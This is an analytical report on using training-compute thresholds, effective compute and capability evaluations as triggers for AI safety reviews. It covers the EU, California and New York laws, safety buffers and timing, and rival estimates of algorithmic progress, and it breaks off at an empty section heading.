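# Reliability of effective compute and capability evaluations as review triggers

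## What a review trigger must measure, and by when

A review trigger is a measurable condition that, once met, obliges someone, such as a company's safety team, its board or a government office, to reassess an AI system or the rules that bind it. The condition may be based on the amount of computation that went into a model, its score on a set of tests, or a demonstration that it can do a particular dangerous task, such as guiding a novice through the laboratory steps of making a pathogen. Several companies' safety policies and a few laws include such triggers, usually as the first half of an "if-then commitment": if a model reaches a stated point, the developer must take a stated measure.

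The older way to schedule reviews is by date, as when a regulator inspects every year or a company reviews its own rules every six months. Dates are easy to administer, and it is always clear when a review is due. But AI systems do not improve at a steady rate. In a slow year reviewers go over much the same system again, while in a fast one a system may gain a dangerous ability in February that nobody examines until December.

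*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposed policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, so that requirements tighten if progress is rapid and relax if it slows. In a call for research on AI testing, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy noted that people with very different beliefs about the pace of AI can accept the same conditional rule. Someone who expects slow progress gives up little by agreeing to the rule, because they don't expect it to take effect. But these policies depend on accurate tests of whether AI has reached the milestones.

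The underlying problem is what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Policymakers can entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. When they set a trigger, they decide in advance how much evidence is enough to start a review, without the pressure of a finished model and a launch date.

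Scheduled reviews still have a role. A threshold that suited last year's models may be wrong for this year's, so *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposes reviewing the trigger itself at regular intervals. Developers also combine scheduled and measured triggers. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, they may set in advance a jump in performance or a length of time after which they test a model thoroughly, however far from dangerous it seems.

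A review trigger guards a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards or a new decision. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) analysis uses "tripwires" for abilities that could pose catastrophic risks and so call for strong, possibly costly measures. A policy could instead set its limits in terms of risk, which is the real concern, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives a practical reason to prefer capability, which is that testers can evaluate what a model can do more easily than they can estimate how much harm will follow. Public release is also a poor marker. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that safety policy should follow demonstrated capability, because demonstration, deployment and wider social effects may come at quite different times.

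### From a cheap number to a review

Testing a model properly for a dangerous ability takes experts, time and money, so developers work in stages. When a cheap proxy passes a set point, testers run fuller tests. People then judge from the results whether the model is near or over the capability threshold, and a review begins. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from an organisation that tests AI models, sets out a similar order for companies still behind the leaders, starting with low-cost general tests and moving on to "pre-hazard" thresholds and then to thresholds for hazardous abilities.

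The proxy is meant to sort models quickly. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute should serve only as an initial filter. They compare it with ecological risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency, where officials check whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before they study it thoroughly.

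Compute measures risk only indirectly. It correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with the model's abilities, which in turn correlate with risk, and Heim and Koessler grant that none of these correlations is perfect. A small model trained mainly on biological sequences can be dangerous yet fall below a threshold meant for general chatbots, while a large model with weak abilities can exceed it and pose no threat. Heim and Koessler therefore use compute to trigger only light or reversible duties, such as notifying a regulator and running tests, and rely on better evidence to choose lasting safeguards.

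Fuller tests vary in depth. The quickest compares the new model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A slower kind checks for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck to serious harm, such as practical laboratory work. In the most realistic kind, volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for the whole task, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure the difference. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues observe that all these tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that failed may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. There may also be no suitable test ready when the proxy triggers a review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which the AI company Magic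 commits to halting further model development in that case until the tests are ready.

Scores then need interpretation. A model that answers virology questions as well as a doctoral researcher may or may not make an attack more likely, depending on what else the attacker lacks. The Frontier Model Forum considers moving from a test score to a judgement of real danger one of the most challenging parts of the work. The people making that judgement can err because they lack knowledge or because a launch is close, and some developers keep the people who test separate from the people who decide. Even a correct judgement about capability may not settle the decision. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of decisions to publish AI models openly, points out that two equally capable models can warrant different treatment if, for example, attackers already have a substitute for one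 of them.

Finally, somebody has to open the review and have the authority to act on it. The failures at this step are organisational. Responsibility can be spread so widely that nobody makes the decision, or reviewers can reach a sound conclusion and then find that the safeguards it calls for are months from completion.

### Compute and the other quantities

Compute in this sense is a total, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), rather than a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled. One Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

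The standard estimate for a whole training run comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study of how language models improve with size. A model of this kind consists of N adjustable numbers, its parameters, and reads text in word fragments called tokens. To process one token it multiplies by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much, 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for D tokens:

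C ≈ 6ND

*EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, an article on the news site PPC Land, reports a European Commission example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text. Multiplying 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, about what 400 A100 chips would do in a week running constantly at full speed.

The formula is an approximation. It omits some computation that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect this because it stays fairly small until that length, in tokens, approaches twelve times the width of the model's internal representation. Models that take very long inputs can exceed that threshold. Some models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them N should include only those parameters.

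In pretraining, a model first learns patterns from a very large amount of text, typically by predicting the next token. Pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity) measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text held back from training. Post-training follows, and consists mainly of fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Compute for reinforcement learning must be counted separately because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10N for each token of an attempt: 2N for the forward pass that generates it, 2N for a forward pass through a reference model, and 6N for ordinary training.

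A model's performance can still change after training, even though its parameters stay fixed, because it also depends on scaffolding and inference compute. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, and more of it lets the model reason at greater length or try more solutions. C includes neither. A test result therefore describes a model in a particular setup, and someone with a better setup may get better performance from the same model. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance in a test, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what the test showed and what the model can do with better elicitation.

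Developers also find better methods, which reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. This reduction over time is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute accounts for it by multiplying training compute by a factor for better algorithms and data, relative to a reference date or method. If new methods need only a quarter of the operations, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. Researchers express other improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the benefit. A capability index fits one score to many benchmark results and does not use the training inputs.

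### The timing condition

A trigger can measure the right thing and still be useless if it fires too late for anyone to respond. Call the moment it fires t₁, and the moment a model crosses the capability threshold t₂. The review comes in time only if

t₂ − t₁ > time to test + time to judge + time to act

The left side is the lead time. On the right side, testing is the part with the best-known duration. The Frontier Model Forum says that testing a model approaching a threshold of concern takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if early findings need follow-up. Acting may mean building new safeguards, securing the model's files against theft or amending a regulation, any of which can take far longer than testing.

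To gain lead time, a policy can include a safety buffer, a margin between the point where the trigger fires and the capability threshold. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want large buffers because tests miss things, and expect better tests to allow smaller ones. Buffers are set in compute or test points, so the time they provide depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a company sets its trigger at a quarter of the effective compute where it expects the threshold to lie. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, the company has a year to respond. If it grows sixteenfold, the company has six months. In general, a buffer of factor b lasts ln b / ln g years when the quantity grows by a factor of g each year. A fixed buffer therefore gives the least time when progress is fastest, which is when the policy relies on it most.

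Periodic measurement shortens the lead time further. A developer who measures every few months learns that a model has crossed the trigger only at the next measurement, so t₁ is the date of that measurement. A single training run can also take a model past both the trigger and the threshold, leaving no lead time.

One remedy is to trigger the review earlier. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers, who plan large runs in advance, notify the authorities when they commit the resources for pretraining, before the model exists. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes watching for precursory capabilities, which are smaller skills that a dangerous capability requires, and treating them as "penultimate redlines". Watching for these precursors helps only if researchers have identified them correctly and models acquire them some time before the dangerous capability.

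The harm from a missed deadline depends on the type of danger. Misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide release, so a developer who discovers late that a model enables such misuse can still withhold it. If a model might act on its own, or a capable state might steal it, the danger can begin during training.

### Missed, late and false triggers

A missed trigger never fires, even though a model crosses the threshold. A late trigger fires with less lead time than the response requires. A false alarm is a trigger that fires when the model is not near the threshold.

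The public bears most of the harm from a missed trigger, since nobody has prepared safeguards and people outside the company had no say in where it set the trigger. The developer may later face lawsuits or lose trust, but only after the harm is done. A late trigger affects both. The public is in danger from the time the model crosses the threshold until the safeguards work, and the developer may have to stop a project midway or rush out protections based on unfinished tests.

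False alarms delay developers with unneeded testing, keep customers waiting, and take up regulators' staff time. Heim and Koessler add that cheaper computation and better algorithms can bring a fixed compute threshold within reach of startups and academics, who are least able to handle the paperwork. Over time, repeated false alarms may also lead reviewers to stop taking alarms seriously, leaving them less prepared for a real one.

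Lowering the set point reduces missed and late triggers but increases false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may lean towards testing too many models, because overlooking a harmful capability has worse consequences than running extra tests. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues make the same argument for society as a whole, saying that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early. This argument is very strong when an alarm only starts a test. It is weaker when the alarm by itself stops a release, because a false alarm then also withholds any benefits the model would have had. A company that sets its own trigger also has a reason to set it too high, because it bears the losses from its own false alarms but only part of the harm from a miss.

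## Fixed training-compute thresholds in law

Legislatures have mostly chosen the simplest kind of trigger, a fixed number of training operations, which companies cannot raise themselves. Developers have extra duties if training a model takes more operations than this threshold, most of which do not apply below it, however capable the model is. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶ FLOP.

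### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm to society, once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider tracks the compute and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model and its hardware. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or how many people use it. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole Act.

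Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, the EU's count includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning fits the description, though it is not one of the listed examples. Generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, can add a lot of compute. A model with 500 billion active parameters uses about 10¹² operations for each token it generates, so generating five trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or half the EU's threshold, not counting the compute used to train on that text.

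California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer, but the definition does not mention synthetic data. According to the National Law Review, the law covers anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, which must publish a safety framework. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The law has no equivalent of the EU's notification requirement, so each developer determines for itself whether a model exceeds the threshold.

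Changing California's threshold requires another act of the legislature. Earlier drafts of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but amendments replaced that power with an annual report from the Department of Technology, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only recommend changes, and it must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law and align with a federal definition where that suits the California law's purposes.

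New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's frontier AI law with the other two. At the federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would set the threshold at 10²⁵, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Despite its lower threshold, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

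These differences in counting matter because the field has no agreed standard. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and post-training. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators do the same. They argue that scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pretraining compute, and that re-measuring every version would create too much paperwork because other companies often fine-tune a model many times. They add that, when they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining.

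That last reason is weaker now that developers use reinforcement learning on a large scale. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would be below California's threshold by Heim and Koessler's count but above it by the statute's. Their concern about paperwork is still valid, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed it with a second threshold. Using more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model would have made it a new covered model, while smaller modifications would have left it a derivative of the old one.

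### Why legislators chose compute

Developers know a model's total training compute early, and Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or training data, which developers guard closely. Testing a model's abilities may require far more intrusive access.

Compute is also hard to game. A developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker. With a fixed design and training method, however, using less compute generally produces a worse model. Heim and Koessler treat better algorithms as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That is fair to developers, but in either case the regulator has a model below the threshold that is as capable as one above it.

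A high compute threshold also exempts most startups and universities, without the law having to define them, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. Other EU laws use similarly rough measures of size. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose, although the number of users is a poor measure of harm.

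These advantages make compute suitable as a first filter, but they do not determine where the threshold should be set. Heim and Koessler see reason to lower it as algorithms improve, and to raise it if there is evidence that models just above it are harmless or if many small developers cross it. The two expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually over an extended period.

### How far the number drifts

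Suppose algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. A capability that takes C₀ operations today will then take, after t years,

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Estimates of g differ widely: Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about 6, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range from 3 to 60. For a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, three values give these results:

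| Progress per year | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |

At the slowest rate, a model with this capability still just exceeds the EU threshold after two years. At 6×, it is well below both thresholds. At 16×, a developer could train it 25 times using less than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and at Heim and Koessler's prices each run would cost under $300,000. The calculation assumes that the compute needed for every capability falls at the same rate, which is unlikely. The compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or slower than that for general performance.

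Spending on training is also growing, which pushes more models over the threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing on SB 53, describes the law's annual review as a guard against this "scope creep". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover scores of unremarkable models while missing a dangerous one.

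### Frontier models under 10²⁶

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling study behind the 6ND formula, gave an example of this drift in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss and disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and many had used considerably less. Public estimates had typically been too high. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified on social media that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

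Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. He still thinks compute matters. Developers need vast amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but most of that is not counted in any one model's total.

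A 10²⁶ trigger can miss a dangerous model, which is a serious problem. Under SB 53, a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model, so its release does not require the report that the law attaches to frontier models, even if it is the best model in the world at some dangerous task. Its developer may still be a frontier developer because of another, larger run. In that case the company's general duties continue, but they do not cover this model.

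How often this happens depends on how many exceptions the word "most" allows. In a forum reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He guesses that the first Fable 5 used about 3 × 10²⁶. If so, California's threshold did cover the most capable Claude models of 2026, but only by a factor of three. Nesov also guesses that training methods new in 2026 reduce the compute needed for a given capability by about the same factor, which would let a model of that level be trained with roughly 10²⁶, the threshold itself.

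These are guesses, and his previous ones were too high. He had estimated 3 × 10²⁶ operations for an earlier group of Opus models, but after the disclosure he worked through a figure four times lower. Like any outsider, he had to infer compute from prices and chips. Heim and Koessler say that compute can be checked from outside, but they mean by a cloud provider or a regulator with access to records. The public cannot estimate it to within a factor of four, even with expertise and patience.

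The EU and California definitions also do not mention the numerical precision of the operations they count. Nesov's original figure was in 8-bit operations, which chips usually perform about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Two developers could therefore use the same chips for the same number of weeks and arrive at totals that differ by a factor of two. This difference is small compared with the drift in the table, but it could determine whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

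If a law only requires reports and tests, a missed trigger means one missed review. The consequences are more serious under stricter rules. Barnett considers an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of compute, and finds that algorithmic progress would force governments to keep lowering the limit and eventually let developers train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. According to the forum post, Anthropic's disclosure is a sign that this point may be close.

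### Ways to repair the number

The quickest fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has called for 10²⁵ since June 2026, 机器之心 reports, and that threshold would bring many of its own models back into scope. A tenfold cut offsets 25 months of progress at 3× a year but only ten months at 16×, so it would need repeating. It would also bring in smaller companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden them and help their richer rivals. He puts it about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days after he spoke, Anthropic's disclosure showed that most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times that much compute. His point about cost still holds, because many startups can afford $7 million.

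Regular updates would avoid a new argument over the threshold each time, but someone needs the power to make them. The Commission has that power, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. If progress is 6× a year, each year the legislature takes to act makes the threshold too high by another factor of six. A law could instead lower the threshold automatically, but legislators would then have to guess the rate of progress. If they assumed 3× a year and the true rate was 16×, the threshold would be about 28 times too high after two years.

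Kumar and Manning examine another kind of moving threshold, which covers every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which a small office could manage. But this threshold rises with the largest run, while the compute needed for any given capability falls, so it would be even more likely than a fixed threshold to miss small, efficient models.

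The effect of a company-size test depends on how a law combines it with compute. In SB 53 the revenue test is an additional condition, so it can exempt a developer from the heaviest duties but can't extend them to a model below 10²⁶. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version, with a $100 million test, gives the purpose as sparing small startups. An additional revenue condition answers Sacks fairly well, because a threshold of 10²⁵ that applied only to companies with large revenues would leave startups alone and still cover most frontier developers. To cover a powerful model trained with little compute, a law would have to make size an alternative to compute, so that a large AI developer had duties for all its leading models. Revenue is a poor measure of size for some laboratories, however, because one with billions in investment and no product yet has almost none.

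Capability criteria address the actual concern most directly, but they cannot replace the compute filter because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. The EU's power to designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP can cover models that the compute threshold misses. California has no such power, since the Assembly's amendments excluded foundation models under the compute threshold. But a provider whose model stays under the EU threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, which must learn of the model's abilities in some other way, such as an alert from the Act's scientific panel. By then the model may already be on the market.

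## Estimating effective compute as algorithms improve

Effective compute corrects for the drift of a fixed threshold by multiplying physical compute C, the operations the chips actually perform, by an efficiency multiplier m:

E = m × C

The multiplier is the number of operations an older method would need for each operation of the new one. Anthropic's safety policy once called for tests of dangerous capabilities each time effective compute had grown fourfold.

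Measuring C is mostly record-keeping. The multiplier, m, is much harder to estimate because nobody retrains a frontier model with outdated methods to see how much compute it would have needed. Published estimates of m's growth range from a factor of about 3 per year to about 60.

### Measuring the multiplier inside a company

A developer can estimate the multiplier m from scaling curves. It trains models of different sizes with one set of methods and fits a curve to their performance against training compute. It then does the same with newer methods. At any given level of performance, the horizontal gap between the two curves is m.

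*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) works through an example with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. According to the 2025 curve, the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The multiplier is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3. In 2025 terms, effective compute has grown tenfold in a year, with a factor of 3 from more operations and 3.3 from better methods.

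The company in this example has never used its 2025 methods for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, so it has to extend the old curve to ten times its largest run. The calculation also requires the performance of the finished 2026 model. Raw compute is known before training begins, which was one of its main attractions as a trigger, but a company that wants to estimate effective compute in advance must predict the new model's performance from small trial runs, which can be misleading. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports on a literature review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that developers could not simply scale them up from smaller versions.

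Outsiders can rarely check any of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually good access to evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and neither METR's staff nor Anthropic's own researchers were sure how to combine it. A regulator relying on a company's multiplier would need at least that much access, and the public would have to trust the number without being able to check it.

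### Three estimates from public data

Outside researchers work backwards from released models, and for each one they need a release date, an estimate of its training compute and a measure of its performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains in an essay that the last two are often missing because companies keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy too soon to compare models across many years.

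*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Epoch's Anson Ho, covers the longest period, from 2012 to 2023. After cleaning, its data contained 103 Transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, and 127 models with older designs, largely recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory). Ho's team fitted an equation that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its number of parameters, the amount of training text and its date. They treated the effect of the date, after accounting for size and data, as algorithmic progress. The compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of about 3 a year, halving roughly every eight months. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly factor, which the team later recalculated with newer data, is 1.5 to 64.

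The 2025 *Rosetta Stone* study, also led by Ho, replaced loss with a capability score S fitted to results on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that, for one set of methods, the score rises with the logarithm of training compute:

S = k ln C + b

Here k is how much a given increase in compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same score with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that differed only in size. They had enough data for Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

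The result depends heavily on those twelve models. Taken separately, the first two LLaMA families give estimates of 5× and 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure and could not explain it, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. They put the range at 1× to 50× a year after also allowing for statistical error. The central estimate rose to 9× when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

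The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher chose a capability level, such as a score of 30 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Among models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level, he kept each one that used less training compute than any before it. The slope of a line through those models shows how fast the training compute needed to reach that level is falling. Across a series of levels, the median slope was 16× a year, and an average weighted by how much Scher trusted each level was about 60×. After considering other work, Scher's overall guess was 20×, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

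### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Models compared | Measure of performance | Gains included | Compute needed falls each year by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | Pretraining loss | Pretraining only | 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, without distilled ones | Score fitted to 38 benchmarks | Mostly pretraining | 6× |
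| MIRI | Cheapest model yet at each level, 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | Pretraining and post-training | 16× to 60× |

Part of the gap comes from post-training. The 2024 study used pretraining loss, which describes a base model and so doesn't reflect anything developers do to it afterwards. Benchmark scores do reflect those changes, and the period Scher studied includes the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. However, Scher's compute figures mostly cover pretraining. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10 per cent to the compute for most of these models, but much more for a few, such as xAI's Grok 4.

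Reasoning models also produce far more text when they answer. As a check on the trend, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about 11 times less training compute, equivalent to a 46-fold reduction per year. But the newer model produced around 60 million tokens on the ten benchmarks, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running the benchmarks cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. A training-compute multiplier doesn't include this difference.

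The estimates also measure different kinds of progress. Scher's figure is for catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reproduce an existing level of capability with less compute. This is easier than advancing the frontier because followers know that the goal is achievable, may have read how the leader did it, and can train their own model on the outputs of the leader's larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of its larger teacher, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training compute. The usual accounting treats this as a gain of more than thirtyfold because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. But distillation would not have let anyone use BERT's full training compute to build something thirty times better, since there was no stronger teacher to copy. Ho and colleagues therefore left out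 models they knew were distilled, while Scher included them, which is reasonable for a study of catch-up.

The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis index includes many recent tests that require a model to use tools or carry out a long task. Developers did little training for such work in 2023, so the index makes older models look worse, and progress since then look faster, than a test from 2023 would. Newer models' training data may also have included benchmark questions, or their developers may have trained them specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

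Soon after Scher published, a critic objected that a few inefficient models were driving the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had a reputation for using a great deal of compute to make up for mediocre methods. If such a model is the first to reach some level, the next ordinary model looks like a breakthrough. Something like this happened when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores about a week after Grok 3 with far less estimated compute, a difference nobody attributes to a week's research. But when Scher removed both models and reran the analysis, the weighted average fell only from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim.

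The critic's second complaint is stronger. The slopes for individual capability levels ranged from 2× to almost 30,000× a year, and a method that gives such different answers for neighbouring levels cannot support a precise figure. Scher agreed that nobody should rely on the exact number. The two ended up with similar views, since the critic's own forecast for the year to September 2026 implied that the lowest training compute of any model at one chosen level would fall by a factor of about 13. Scher's result still supports the claim that catch-up is a good deal faster than 3× a year, but the 60× in the title depends on a few very steep slopes.

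The lower figures have a different weakness, because the 2024 study wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one date. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data. If developers with better methods also tend to have more compute, a statistical model can attribute the effect of one to the other. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the bias could run in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study found. Epoch AI's essay, written by one of the study's researchers, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

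Agreement between estimates does not prove them right either. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that three similar figures measure different things: the 3× a year from the 2024 study, a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another 3× from a study of AI prices. Byrnes thinks the 2024 figure largely reflects the growing benefit of one old invention, the Transformer, as models get bigger, and that Amodei's may count some progress twice. The price study concerns the cost of running models, which he thinks falls mainly because developers distil ever better large models into small ones.

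Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems with connecting them reduce the share of their capacity it can use from 60 to 40 per cent. If its engineers bring the share back up to 60 per cent, they make training 1.5 times faster and might record this as a 1.5× efficiency gain. But anyone tracking the company's compute will count the extra operations as growth in C, so multiplying the two counts the same improvement twice. For a trigger, the remedy is to keep such gains out of m, since C already includes them if it is the number of operations performed.

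Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer and one correction to training practice, total less than 10×. He checks this against nanochat, a recent small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 but cost $73 instead of about $43,000. He guesses that this roughly 600-fold saving divides into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from engineering, 5× from better learning methods and 8× from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, by a combined 40× in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. Byrnes says he is not an expert in training these models. His comparison is also at GPT-2's level of ability, where reasoning training and other recent methods matter little.

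Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year when all training is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. That interval is a fair summary of the evidence, but it is too wide to use for setting a trigger. The essay also notes that the central figure looks odd over a longer period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so 10× a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs. Better training data could account for much of that gain, as could an effect that most of these estimates leave out.

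### Gains that grow with the size of the run

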